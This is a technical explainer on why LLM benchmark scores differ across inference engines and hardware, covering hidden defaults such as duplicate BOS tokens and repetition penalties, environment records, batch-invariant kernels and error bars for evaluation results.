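The answers changed more than the scores. The DeepSeek model's final answers with Ollama and with transformers differed on 27.37% of GSM8K problems (about 361). This is an extreme case, but in many others the answers also differed on more questions than the gap in scores would suggest. On GPQA, the same model's output was on average more than 9,000 tokens shorter with Ollama than with transformers.

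The choice of engine matters less when the goal is only to rank models, provided that all the models run on the same engine. Pape and colleagues found the five models in the same order as with transformers in 19 of 20 combinations of engine and test. The exception was LMDeploy on GPQA, where Qwen3 4B trailed the DeepSeek model by one question instead of leading it by five, as it did with transformers.

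Comparing scores from different engines is riskier. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B beat the DeepSeek model on every engine. But Llama's score with Ollama (74.30%) was below the DeepSeek model's score with transformers, so a reader who compared those two scores would get the order wrong. The reader also can't correct for the engine by adding a fixed number of points, because Ollama had the worst average rank across all the models and tests but the best for Qwen3 30B.

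Pape and colleagues checked whether the gaps between engines depended on their set-up by repeating GSM8K with the Llama and DeepSeek models. The largest gap on an L40 GPU was 17.2 points. Changing the GPU moved each engine's score by less than one point, so the engine mattered far more than the hardware here. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 instead of using greedy decoding barely changed the gaps. These checks cover only two small models and one test, and the study included no model above 30 billion parameters. Greedy decoding makes some reasoning models, including the DeepSeek one, repeat themselves, so the DeepSeek model's absolute scores are not a good guide to its ability.

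### Two hidden defaults

To find the causes, Pape and colleagues changed one feature of an engine at a time and reran GSM8K and GPQA with three of the models. Two defaults accounted for most of the large gaps.

One difference was an extra token at the start of the prompt. Many models expect text to begin with a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, and their chat templates supply it. Ollama also added a BOS token, even though the researchers had used the option for sending a prompt unaltered. LMDeploy did the same for the DeepSeek model. The affected models' templates already include the token, so the models presumably received it twice.

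Removing the duplicate BOS token raised Llama's GSM8K score with Ollama by 8.34 points, from 74.30% to 82.64%. The DeepSeek model gained 7.35 points with Ollama and 4.70 with LMDeploy. Qwen3 4B was unaffected because its template has no BOS token. Most people who use Ollama let it apply its own template, and these results do not show whether that also produces a duplicate.

The other default was a repetition penalty, which makes the model less likely to reuse tokens it recently produced. In the usual method, the engine divides the logit of each such token by the penalty if the logit is positive, and multiplies it by the penalty if the logit is negative. Ollama's penalty was 1.1, which reduces a logit of 20 to about 18.2, a far larger change than a different GPU usually causes. The penalty also affects greedy decoding, because the engine applies it before picking the top token.

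Switching off the repetition penalty by setting it to 1.0 raised the DeepSeek model's GSM8K score by 11.67 points and Llama's by 1.67, but didn't improve Qwen3 4B's. The penalty probably lowered scores because a worked solution to a mathematics problem has to repeat numbers and names.

The two gains for the DeepSeek model add up to 19 points, more than the 16.6-point gap, so the effects must overlap. Still, the defaults account for nearly all of the disagreement on this test. Excluding Ollama, and with the extra token removed from LMDeploy, the DeepSeek model scores between 78.2% and 78.5% on all the remaining programs.

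### Drift with no fixed direction

The other features that Pape and colleagues changed affect only the arithmetic. With prefix caching, an engine keeps its intermediate results for the start of a prompt and reuses them when another prompt starts the same way. The engine therefore processes the prompt in pieces, which changes the order of addition. A CUDA graph is a recorded series of GPU operations that the engine can replay as a unit to save time.

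Tie-breaking is a problem because FP16 has so few digits that two tokens can have the same logit. In a tie, PyTorch, which transformers runs on, picks the token with the lower token ID. LMDeploy compares tokens in parallel, so its choice depends on which thread finishes first.

The next table gives the range of changes in score across the models and engines tested, in percentage points.

| Change to the engine | GSM8K | GPQA Diamond |
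|---|---|---|
| Remove the added BOS token (Ollama, LMDeploy) | +4.7 to +8.3 | 0 to +4.5 |
| Switch off the repetition penalty (Ollama) | 0 to +11.7 | 0 to +2.0 |
| Switch off prefix caching (four engines) | −1.1 to +0.5 | −1.0 to +3.5 |
| Switch off CUDA graphs (SGLang, vLLM) | 0 to +0.2 | −1.5 to +1.5 |
| Break ties as PyTorch does (LMDeploy) | −0.5 to +0.1 | −3.5 to 0 |

Correcting a hidden default never lowered a score in these tests. The arithmetic changes raised some scores and lowered others. A shift of 3.5 points on GPQA is a net change of seven questions. Even when a score stayed the same, some individual answers changed. Pape and colleagues compared the engines' calculations layer by layer and found small differences that built up, rather than a single faulty layer.

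An evaluator can correct a default once they know about it. Drift is harder to remove, because it comes from the features that make the engines fast. Recording whether prefix caching and CUDA graphs were on helps someone trying to repeat the run.

### How a default can pass for drift

Differences in prompt handling can look like differences between inference engines. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference* (Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on six benchmarks, using vLLM, Ollama and transformers, which it called both directly and through two wrappers. One wrapper, from the application toolkit LangChain, used the same copy of the model in memory as the direct calls. But it handled the prompt differently, which shifted Llama 3.2 1B's results by an average of 4.9 points across 14 measures, even with greedy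 decoding.

With vLLM, Llama and Gemma gave practically the same greedy results as with transformers, but Qwen2.5's results differed significantly on 10 of 11 measures. Masoudian and colleagues attribute this to vLLM's kernels, but the default settings they list point to the repetition penalty as another possible cause. Qwen's configuration file, which transformers reads, sets the penalty to 1.1, while the files for the other two models leave it at 1.0. vLLM used 1.0 for all three. The settings listed for the greedy runs do not include the penalty, so Qwen may have run with it in transformers and without it in vLLM. When they set the penalty to 1.1 everywhere, in runs that also used random sampling, vLLM's effect on Qwen fell by about half. This does not establish whether the penalty differed in the greedy runs, which a log of the penalty in force would have shown.

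Their main estimate also depends on whether a leftover penalty affected the greedy runs. About 39% of the variance between frameworks under default settings remains with greedy decoding, so they attribute that share to the frameworks themselves and the rest to sampling and differing defaults. If a penalty did affect the greedy runs, part of the 39% is also due to defaults.

The defaults certainly differ a great deal. These are the values that Masoudian and colleagues found for Llama 3.2 1B when the user specifies nothing. (Top-k limits the random draw to the k most probable tokens. Top-p limits it to the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to p.)

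| Setting | transformers 4.57 | vLLM 0.8.5 | Ollama 0.31.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Top-p | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Top-k | 50 | off | 40 |
| Repetition penalty | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Maximum new tokens | 20 | 16 | unlimited |

An evaluator who notices answers stopping after 16 tokens will soon find the cause. A repetition penalty leaves no such obvious trace.

### Why the version number is not enough

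If a report gives only the engine's version, finding that version's defaults may take a lot of searching, as Ollama's repetition penalty shows. Pape and colleagues found a default of 1.1 in version 0.13.5, and Masoudian and colleagues still found it in 0.31.1, but by late November 2026 Ollama's *Modelfile Reference* gave the default as 1.0. Ollama runs llama.cpp underneath, but readers can't assume the two share defaults. According to the *llm sampling parameters guide* (2025), llama.cpp's default was already 1.0 when Ollama's was 1.1.

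Sometimes even the exact version does not determine the setting. vLLM's *Offline Inference With Default Generation Config* explains that version 0.6.6 ignored the settings recommended by a model's developer unless the user asked for them. Later, vLLM changed its server to apply the developer's configuration file automatically. When a user reported puzzling output from Qwen2.5-VL, ywang96 (2025), a member of the project, traced it to this change, which at the time affected the server but not vLLM called directly from Python. The model's file set top-k to 1, so the server used greedy decoding whatever temperature the user requested.

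Ollama's default temperature also depended on how a program reached the server. Until version 0.40.14, released on 3 November 2026, a program that didn't specify a temperature got 1.0 through the OpenAI-compatible address and the model's packaged value through Ollama's own chat address, according to Releasebot's *Ollama Release Notes* (2026). Six days later, another release stopped one of the OpenAI-compatible addresses from silently truncating by default.

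Defaults can also come with the model download. According to release notes posted by the Package Updates account on the Cloudron forum, Ollama 0.17.5 fixed a missing penalty that had caused Qwen 3.5 models to repeat themselves. Users were told they might have to download the model again, so two people with the same engine version could have had different settings.

The environment record needs the values that the engine applied to each request, including those that nobody chose. Setting values explicitly is a good habit, but it only covers the settings an evaluator knows about. Pape and colleagues carefully controlled the temperature, the template and the output limit, but the engine still applied a repetition penalty they hadn't set.

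The record also needs the exact token IDs that the model received. The prompt text isn't enough, because the engine may add a token after the evaluator's software has saved the text. A doubled BOS token is easy to see in a list of IDs, because the same number appears twice at the start.

### When the engine refuses the request

For models that use tools, the engine can determine whether the model runs at all. The evaluator's software sends a list of available tools with the request. The engine uses the chat template to write the list into the prompt, then converts the model's text into a structured tool call that software can execute. If the engine lacks support for either step for a given model, the test may fail for reasons unrelated to the model's ability.

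Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, ran nine small models on a coding task through Ollama 0.30.8. When a request to Phi-3 or either of two Gemma 3 models included a tool list, Ollama rejected it with an error that the model does not support tools. The scaffold, the software that prompts the model and runs its tool calls, retried several times, then saved a generic error message in the transcript as if the model had written it. Counting tool calls in the transcripts would have given these models a score of 0%, although they had never run.

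Other engines handled the same request differently. llama.cpp accepted it and ran the same weight files for Phi-3 and the smaller Gemma model. SGLang accepted it for the two models tested, but returned the tool calls as ordinary text unless the user had chosen a parser at launch. vLLM rejected it by default for any model. When Tang and Zheng described the tools in the prompt instead of sending the tool list, Phi-3 made valid calls in an average of 38% of its turns.

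No single way of offering the tools suited every model. Adding a written description to the normal tool list raised the share of valid calls from 23% to 82% for Qwen2.5-Coder 3B and from 60% to 82% for Llama 3.2. With the description alone, Qwen reached 84%, but Llama fell to 44%. Tang and Zheng recommend using one fixed interface to compare models, but accept that an evaluation of a complete system may use whichever one suits each model. Either choice is defensible, but readers need to know which one the evaluator made.

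These percentages are rough, since each model attempted only eight instances of the task. The 95% interval for Phi-3's 38% runs from 12% to 75%, and Tang and Zheng decline to rank the models. The refusals are much firmer evidence, because Ollama rejected the affected models every time, on this task and two others. But they apply to one release of Ollama, and a later release may treat the same models differently.

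The engine can also force the output into the format of a valid tool call. With this option, all nine models produced a valid call in all eight single-step trials. In a full task, though, a model that must call a tool at every turn cannot finish. Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B ran for 869 turns before the researchers stopped it.

An environment record for a tool-use test should include the engine's version, the tool-call parser and any forced output format. The log should record each refused request, timeout or empty response as a separate outcome, with the original error. An evaluator who finds a score of 0% can then check whether the model ever received the request.

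## Recording the environment of a model you run yourself

No single tool collects the whole environment record of a self-hosted model. Some details, such as the batch size at a particular step, are lost unless they are logged during the run, while the driver version is still easy to look up a week later if nobody has updated it.

### Before the run

On a machine with NVIDIA GPUs, most of the hardware details come from nvidia-smi, a command-line program for monitoring the GPUs. According to NVIDIA's manual, the program's query option prints all available information about each GPU, including its official product name, architecture and driver version. The program can also write XML, which is easier for other programs to read than the normal display. Dell's *PowerEdge* troubleshooting page gives a short query that returns each GPU's name, its address in the machine and the version of its VBIOS,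 the firmware stored on the card.

Two hardware settings that are easy to miss are Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) mode and ECC. An administrator can turn either on or off, so the product name alone doesn't show whether they are on. MIG mode divides one GPU into several smaller ones, so a job may get only part of the card named in the record, and the number of processing units can affect which kernel cuBLAS selects. ECC corrects errors in the GPU's memory.

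People often record the wrong CUDA version. nvidia-smi prints the latest version the driver supports, which NVIDIA says is "usually, but not always" the version of the installed toolkit. The versions of the libraries the engine loads, especially cuBLAS, matter more for the model's answers. PyTorch often comes with its own copy of cuBLAS as a Python package, so the list of installed packages is a better place to look.

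That list should be complete. A lock file gives the exact version of every package that should be installed, including the packages that other packages depend on. The evaluator should also save a list of the packages actually installed, in case someone has changed one since the lock file was made. For the inference engine, the evaluator should record the version number and the full launch command, plus the commit if they built the engine from source.

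Some environment variables also belong in the record. These are named values that programs read from the system when they start. Red Hat's *Environment variables*, which covers the company's packaged version of vLLM, lists one that forces vLLM to use a particular version of FlashAttention, a library that computes attention. Two runs can differ in this setting even if their launch commands look the same.

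A copy of the engine itself is also worth keeping, because a version number is of little use if the project has disappeared by the time someone wants to repeat the run. Pape and colleagues counted 200 inference engines in January 2026, including 121 that people could run themselves. Of those 121, 43 had received no changes to their main code in six months.

### As the model loads

A hash identifies a model's weights, which its name does not do because the developer can replace the files and keep the name. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and changing a single bit of the file changes the code. The weights of an 8-billion-parameter model in BF16 take up about 16 GB, so hashing them takes perhaps a minute.

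The alternative is to record where the files came from. Hugging Face's *Lighteval documentation* describes an evaluation tool that saves the model's commit hash from Hugging Face's website "if available". This identifies the published files, but a model that the evaluator has fine-tuned or converted locally has no such commit. Hashing the local files works for both published and locally modified models, and also detects a damaged download.

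The tokenizer and chat template need separate hashes so that a later reader can see which one changed. An evaluator can often override the template when launching the engine, so the template hash should be of the version the engine loaded, which may not be the one in the model's folder.

The number format needs similar care. Lighteval saves the format "as obtained when loading the model config", which may be wrong if the evaluator told the engine to use another. Even the people who wrote the code can be wrong about which format it uses. Yuan and colleagues published code for a method that stores weights in BF16 and calculates in FP32. Cooper and colleagues found that the code chose which layers to store in BF16 by name and missed the large output layer. That layer stayed in FP32, which took up about 1 GB of extra memory on an 8-billion-parameter model with a large vocabulary. A few lines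 of code that count the loaded weights by format would have revealed the mistake.

The evaluator should save the inference engine's resolved settings, meaning the values it uses after combining the launch options, the model's configuration file and its own defaults. Many engines print these when they start, so saving the startup log is often enough. If a request can override a setting, the evaluator also has to log that setting with each request.

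### During the run

The token IDs of every prompt take up little space. At four bytes per token, a thousand prompts of 500 tokens each need about 2 MB.

Batch sizes are harder to record. Cooper and colleagues repeated BF16 runs on the same GPU with greedy decoding and different seeds. On one test, the text differed in 25% of the comparisons between runs, which they attribute to changes in which requests shared a batch. If the engine can't log its batches, the start and end times of the requests give an upper limit on batch size. For example, if no more than eight requests were open at once and nobody else was using the server, no batch can have contained more than eight.

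The way an evaluation counts errors can change the score even when the model's answers stay the same. Suppose a model gets 120 of 198 questions right and six others fail because the server timed out. Counting the failures as wrong gives 60.6%, while leaving them out gives 62.5%. Timeouts are also more likely on questions that need long answers, which tend to be the hard ones. The record should therefore include the original errors, the number of retries, and how the final score treats questions that never succeeded.

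### A date in the prompt

Two runs can use different prompts even when their chat template hashes match. Llama 3.2's template inserts the current date into the prompt, so the prompt changed in tests by Cooper and colleagues that ran past midnight, although the template file stayed the same. As a result, up to 37.60% of the answers diverged between GPUs. The date change also caused differences between runs with different seeds, and both effects appeared even with higher-precision methods meant to remove hardware noise.

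The date's effect would have been very hard to spot in ordinary BF16 runs, because even with the date fixed, 31% to 87% of Llama's answers, depending on the test, differed between at least two of the GPUs. With the higher-precision methods, no answers differed once the date was fixed, so any difference was suspicious. The date could also have distorted comparisons between models by making Llama alone seem unusually sensitive to the GPU, since the templates for the study's Qwen and DeepSeek models have no date field.

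Evaluators who fix the date, as Cooper and colleagues did, should record it, because a different date would produce different prompts. If two runs used different dates, their token IDs for the first question would differ only in the few tokens that spell out the date.

### What existing tools collect

PyTorch includes a script called collect_env, which developers ask users who report a bug to run. vLLM has an extended version. EleutherAI's *LM Evaluation Harness* runs more than 60 benchmarks through transformers, vLLM or an API. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect_ai.log* documents the log format of Inspect, the institute's evaluation framework.

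| Tool | What it collects | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| nvidia-smi | GPU model, firmware, driver, MIG and ECC settings | Everything above the driver |
| PyTorch's collect_env, version 2.6.0 | Operating system, Python, compilers, processor, GPU model, driver, CUDA, some packages | Firmware, inference engine, weights, settings |
| vLLM's collect_env, version 0.15.0 | The same, plus the engine's version and build options, connections between GPUs, environment variables | Firmware, launch options, hashes of the weights |
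| LM Evaluation Harness | Output of PyTorch's script, transformers version, a code commit, some tokenizer details | Engine version when the engine is vLLM |
| Inspect | Code commit, package versions, model arguments, settings, messages, errors and retries | GPU, driver, CUDA, hashes of the weights |

PyTorch's script saves only packages whose names contain certain words, such as "torch", "numpy" or "cublas", so it misses vLLM and transformers. EleutherAI's *Releases* notes record the addition of "environment and transformers version logging" to the harness's results. At least some versions of the harness call PyTorch's script and add the transformers version separately. A result produced with vLLM may therefore include the exact version of transformers but not of vLLM, which generated the answers. An evaluator can fix this by saving the full package list.

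Some of the versions the script does report can also be unreliable. It gets the CUDA version from CUDA's compiler, which may be missing or may not match the libraries PyTorch loads. When it finds several files belonging to cuDNN, NVIDIA's neural-network library, it lists them all under "Probably one of the following". To find the driver version, it searches nvidia-smi's output for the label "Driver Version". NVIDIA has deprecated that label in the program's detailed output and doesn't guarantee that the output format will stay compatible. NVIDIA recommends that long-lived tools instead use NVML, the library behind nvidia-smi.

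Both versions of collect_env remove each GPU's unique ID for privacy. That is sensible for a public bug report, but the ID is useful if one card in a server turns out to be faulty. NVIDIA warns that GPU numbers can change when the machine restarts, so "GPU 3" may later refer to a different card. Evaluators can keep the IDs in a private copy of the record.

UK AISI's log format records much more about the evaluation itself. It stores the commit of the evaluator's code and whether there were uncommitted changes. It distinguishes the arguments the evaluator passed to a task from those left at their defaults. If someone changes a setting during a long run, the log records who did it, when and why, and Inspect can then determine the final settings. By default, however, Inspect saves only the first few raw requests to each model, plus any that failed, so an evaluator who wants them all has to turn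 on full logging.

Inspect has no dedicated fields for the hardware, but it has a general metadata field. An evaluator could run vLLM's script and nvidia-smi on the server and put the output in that field. Running them on the server matters because the harness often runs on a different machine. If the harness connects to a self-hosted model through an API, the environment information in its results describes the computer that sent the questions.

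### Why a container is not enough

Many evaluators run the engine in a container, which packages a program with the libraries it needs and keeps it separate from other software on the machine. Recording the container image's digest, a hash of its contents, is better than recording a tag such as "latest", which the publisher can move to another image. Anyone with the digest can run the same programs with the same libraries on another computer, as long as the image is still available.

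The container still uses the kernel of the host, the machine it runs on. The host also supplies the GPU, its firmware and the part of the driver that runs inside the kernel. NVIDIA's manual lists this kernel-mode driver separately from the CUDA user-mode driver, a library that programs load. The user-mode driver translates GPU kernels from their intermediate form into machine code. It usually comes from the host too, although an image can include its own. Two hosts can therefore run the same image with different drivers, so the record needs the versions of both the kernel-mode and user-mode drivers as well as the image digest.

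Part of the environment can come from outside the container image, and changing that part doesn't change the image's digest. For example, in Red Hat's instructions for running vLLM's script in a container, the launch command for Google's TPU chips gives the container access to the host's accelerator, sets two environment variables and connects a folder on the host that serves as a cache.

A collection script run inside a container can also mix details of the container with details of the host. vLLM's script takes the operating system's name from a file in the image but the kernel version from the host, so a report might pair Ubuntu 22.04 with a kernel from a different system. Both values are correct, but the report doesn't include the name of the host's operating system, so the evaluator has to collect it outside the container.

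### How a record can go wrong

An evaluator who installs the newest version of every package, rather than pinned versions, may get a different score even with the same model, engine and GPU. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) lists eleven releases of Inspect between 6 and 31 October 2026. The first release fixed two scoring functions that had given full marks whenever the correct answer became an empty string after clean-up. The second changed the order of text and images in some prompts, with a warning that baselines "may shift on rerun". The third release's entry is only "Internal improvements", so a reader cannot tell whether it might change any scores.

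Pinning every version prevents such surprises, but it also preserves bugs. An evaluator who had pinned the release before the scoring fix would have kept awarding those undeserved marks. After upgrading, evaluators should rerun an old model with the new software to separate the effect of the upgrade from any difference between models.

**An engine may not apply the requested settings.** The same October release fixed a fault in how Inspect ran models through Hugging Face's software. When requests with different settings arrived at the same time, the model answered all of them with the first request's settings. If the first specified greedy decoding and the second a temperature of 1, the model used greedy decoding for both. A log of the requested settings would not have shown the fault. The safest place to log a setting is in the code that passes it to the model, after any grouping of requests.

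Prompts can have the same problem. Until a release on 25 October, an agent that edited an earlier message could also change UK AISI's log of what the model had received. Saving the token IDs, or at least their hash, when the engine receives the request avoids this, because later edits to the conversation can't change the saved record.

**Secrets in the record.** The environment variables that Red Hat lists include the vLLM server's password and the key to a cloud storage account, as well as settings that select kernels. An evaluator can't publish all the variables, but omitting them all would lose useful information. vLLM's script skips any variable whose name contains "secret", "token", "api", "access" or "password". This would catch Red Hat's examples, but it would also skip a harmless setting for the number of tokens in a batch. The script checks only names, so it would miss a password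 inside a web address if the variable's name contains none of those words.

It is safer to list the variables that may be published and leave out the rest. The same applies to model arguments and to launch commands, which sometimes contain a password. Inspect started removing login details for Bedrock, Amazon's model service, from its logs in version 0.3.55, according to a copy of its changelog on Safety CLI. Logs from earlier versions may still contain them. If a password has appeared in a public record, its owner has to replace it, even if it has since been deleted from the record.

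### An example record

The record below is for an invented run of 198 science questions on a rented machine. A program would store it in a structured file, but a table is easier to read. "Harvested" means a program read the value from the system, "declared" means a person typed it in, and "unknown" means nobody could determine it. The hashes are shortened.

| Field | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
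| GPUs | 2 × NVIDIA H100 80GB HBM3, MIG off, ECC on | Harvested |
| GPU firmware | VBIOS 96.00.89.00.01 | Harvested |
| Driver | Kernel-mode 580.95.05, user-mode CUDA 13.0 | Harvested |
| Host kernel | 6.8.0-79 | Harvested |
| Host operating system | Ubuntu 24.04, according to the rental company | Declared |
| Container digest | 9f2c…e1 | Harvested |
| Packages | Full list, hash 41be…07 | Harvested |
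| cuBLAS | 12.9.1.4 | Harvested |
| Inference engine | vLLM 0.15.0 | Harvested |
| Launch options | BF16, 2-way tensor parallelism, at most 32 requests per batch | Harvested |
| Weights | Hash c07a…5d, all in BF16 | Harvested |
| Origin of the weights | Fine-tuned in-house from a public 8-billion-parameter model | Declared |
| Tokenizer and chat template | Hashes 88d1…3b and e604…92 | Harvested |
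| TF32 in Triton kernels | – | Unknown |
| Settings applied | Temperature 0, repetition penalty 1.0, at most 16,384 new tokens | Harvested |
| Date in the prompt | Fixed at 1 November 2026 | Declared |
| Prompts | 198 lists of token IDs, hash 2ab9…f4 | Harvested |
| Batch size at each step | – | Unknown |
| Errors | 3 timeouts, all successful on the second attempt | Harvested |
| Evaluation code | Commit 7d1e04b, no uncommitted changes | Harvested |
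| Score | 122 of 198 (61.6%) | Harvested |

Readers can use the status column to judge how far to trust each value. If a declared value looks odd, a typing mistake is a reasonable first guess. Writing "unknown" is better than leaving out the field, because a missing field could mean that the setting didn't apply or that nobody thought of it.

Suppose a colleague repeats this run on another machine and gets 114 questions right, or 57.6%. The hashes of the prompts and weights match, so the gap didn't come from the date, the template, an extra token at the start or a different model file. But the colleague's machine has A100s and an older driver, and the batch sizes are unknown for both runs. The two records aren't enough to determine which of these differences caused the eight-question gap. The colleague could first rerun the test on both machines one question at a time. If the gap disappeared,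 the batches would be the likely cause. If it remained, the colleague could then install the same driver on both.

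## Making runs repeat exactly, or averaging over the differences

Even if the colleague in that example found the cause of the eight-question gap, the two scores would still disagree. Evaluators can deal with such differences either by controlling the arithmetic so tightly that every run produces the same tokens, or by repeating the test several times and reporting the average with a margin of error.

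The simplest way to get the same tokens on one machine is to send one request at a time, so that the batch size never changes. This is practical for a few hundred short questions, but on a large test it wastes most of the GPU's capacity.

### Batch-invariant kernels

A batch-invariant kernel adds up the numbers for each request in the same order, however many other requests share the batch. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab popularised the idea in September 2025. Its post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by Horace He, describes asking a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times with greedy decoding. The model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 were identical.

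In a language model, normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention involve long sums that a GPU may divide differently as the batch changes. For matrix multiplication, Horace He used one kernel configuration for every batch size, which was about 20% slower than cuBLAS.

Attention is harder because its sums run over all the earlier tokens, and fast kernels split those sums into more or fewer pieces depending on how busy the GPU is. With 1,000 earlier tokens, such a kernel might use four pieces of 250. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of the pieces, giving three of 256 and one of 232, so the sums are split in the same places whatever else the GPU is doing.

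In He's speed test, vLLM took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 short answers with its normal kernels, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds after an improvement to that version's attention kernel. Even with batch-invariant kernels, the answers can change with the type of GPU or the software version.

### What vLLM and SGLang now offer

SGLang users can turn on a deterministic mode with one launch option. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), a post by the project's developers, runs in this mode took 34% longer on average with two of the attention libraries and 45–55% longer with a third. In 50 trials of each test prompt, normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs for a single prompt, while deterministic mode produced only one.

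The mode also works with random sampling. For each token *i*, SGLang computes

zᵢ / T + gᵢ

where zᵢ is the logit, T is the temperature and gᵢ is a random number generated from the seed. It then picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers follow a particular distribution, called the Gumbel distribution, which gives every token exactly its usual probability of being picked. The same seed and logits therefore always produce the same token.

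When averaging several runs in this mode, each run needs its own seed, which should be included in the environment record. According to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, the mode uses a seed of 42 unless the request specifies another, so asking the same question ten times without changing the seed gives the same answer ten times. The scores would have a standard deviation of zero, which doesn't measure how much the model's answers vary.

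vLLM has a similar mode, still in beta, which users turn on with an environment variable. An older edition of vLLM's *Batch Invariance* required an NVIDIA GPU from the H100's generation or later. The current *Batch Invariance* page from vLLM also covers the A100's generation and some AMD and Intel chips. It lists several dozen tested models, including DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, and warns that the mode may be slower without saying by how much.

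Until fairly recently, vLLM's server had no such option. An older edition of vLLM's *Reproducibility* page said that repeatable scheduling was "almost impossible" when requests arrive over a network. The current edition recommends batch invariance for servers. People who call vLLM directly from Python can instead turn off multiprocessing, which makes the engine group requests the same way each time. Either way, vLLM guarantees the same results only on the same hardware with the same vLLM version, so the evaluator still has to record both.

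Turning on batch invariance does not guarantee that it works on a particular machine. monishver11's *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`* describes a vLLM test that checks whether two ways of generating text give the same output with batch invariance on. The test failed intermittently on L4 GPUs but passed on other hardware. SGLang includes a test that counts the different outputs, and it is sensible to run something similar before a long evaluation.

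### Getting the same answer on different GPUs

Calculating in FP32 makes most answers agree across GPU types, but Yuan and colleagues estimate that it doubles both memory use and running time compared with BF16. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the large weight matrices in BF16 and converts each one to FP32 just before using it, so all the arithmetic is in FP32. It needs 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged when the researchers changed the batch size and GPU configuration.

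LayerCast makes the rounding differences much smaller but doesn't remove them, because each type of GPU still adds the numbers in its own order. ReproFuse, by Cooper and colleagues, uses a fixed order. It divides each sum based only on the shape of the matrices, then combines the pieces in a set sequence. It also avoids the tensor cores, whose rounding varies between generations, and uses the GPU's ordinary arithmetic units, which follow a published standard down to the last bit. The matrix multiplications in the model's linear layers, which make up most of the computation, gave bit-identical results on an A100, an L40S and an H100 in all seven test cases.

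Cooper and colleagues then compared complete answers from three models on four tests. With LayerCast, some answers differed between GPUs in five of the twelve combinations of model and test, though never on more than 0.51% of the problems. With ReproFuse, answers differed on only one problem in one combination. They traced the difference to the attention kernel on the H100, which ReproFuse does not replace. The final answer to that problem was the same on all three GPUs, which illustrates why Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, advises measuring the effect on the task separately from differences in the text.

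ReproFuse was 1.17 to 1.43 times as fast as LayerCast on the A100 and H100, and 1.6 to 3.1 times as fast on the L40S. It is faster mainly because it reads the weights from memory in BF16, while LayerCast writes out an FP32 copy and reads that. But because ReproFuse avoids the tensor cores, its matrix multiplications typically took 2.4 times as long as TF32 on the tensor cores when generating text, and 5.6 times as long when processing prompts. Its results are independent of batch size only up to 64 requests, because it switches to another kernel configuration above that. An evaluator using it should set the engine's batch limit to 64 or lower.

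### Checking fast answers with a replay

Batch-invariant kernels slow down every request in a batch, even if only one needs a repeatable answer. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) measured this on a server handling eleven requests at once. SGLang generated a total of 931 tokens per second in normal mode and 415 in deterministic mode, which only one of the eleven requests needed.

The LLM-42 system first generates tokens at full speed and then checks them. After every few dozen tokens, it runs them through the model again in a batch of fixed size, filling any empty places with dummy tokens, so the replay always adds numbers in the same order. The replay is fast because the model can process tokens it already has in parallel.

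If the replay picks the same tokens, LLM-42 releases them to the user. At the first mismatch, it keeps the replay's token, discards everything after it and resumes generating from there. It also replaces the stored intermediate results with those from the replay, because rounding differences left in them could change a later token. In the test with eleven requests, LLM-42 generated 911 tokens per second.

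Most evaluators need every answer to be repeatable, which removes much of this advantage. Even then, LLM-42 was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on seven of eight workloads and 6% slower on the other. It regenerated at most 11% of the tokens.

But LLM-42 is a prototype, and Gond and colleagues measured its speed with only one model, which has 8 billion parameters. LLM-42 briefly pauses all requests during each check. It also doesn't support prefix caching between requests, which is a drawback for tests that put the same worked examples before every question. It only makes answers repeatable on one type of GPU.

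### How much a score varies by chance

None of these methods measures how far a score might be from the model's true ability. If a model gets 75% on GPQA Diamond's 198 questions, the textbook standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 198), or 3.1 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about ±6 points.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits this error into a part due to the choice of questions and a part due to variation between runs. If an evaluator runs n questions K times each and averages the results, the variance of the score is

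(V_questions + V_answers / K) / n

V_questions is the variance in the model's chance of success across questions. V_answers is the variance in the result across repeated answers to the same question, averaged over all questions.

Suppose a model always gets 99 of the 198 questions right and has a 50% chance on each of the other 99. Its expected score is 75%, V_questions is 0.0625 and V_answers is 0.125. The table shows the standard error in percentage points.

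| Number of runs | If the questions could also have been different | For these 198 questions only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Unlimited | 1.8 | 0 |

The last column applies when someone reruns the same questions to see whether a new driver has changed the score. The middle column applies to claims about the model's knowledge of science in general, for which more runs soon stop helping.

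Treating ten runs of 198 questions as 1,980 independent answers gives a standard error of just under 1 point instead of the correct 1.9, because ten answers to one question provide little information about other questions. Related questions cause a similar problem. DROP, a reading test, has several questions about each passage, and Miller found that allowing for this increased the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

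Greedy decoding removes V_answers if the arithmetic is repeatable, but Miller advises against lowering the temperature for this purpose. In one of his examples, a model takes a true/false test, and its chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. V_questions is then 1/12 and V_answers is 1/6. With greedy decoding, the model is always right on questions where its chance was above 50% and always wrong on the rest. V_answers falls to zero, but V_questions triples to 1/4. The total is still 1/4, as it was for a single run with random sampling, but repeating the test can no longer reduce it. Changing the temperature can also change the expected score.

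### Comparing two engines on the same questions

When two engines run the same questions, the evaluator should compare them question by question. Suppose only engine A is right on 12 of the 198 questions, and only engine B is right on 5. On the other 181, both are right or both are wrong. Engine A therefore scores seven questions higher, or about 3.5 percentage points.

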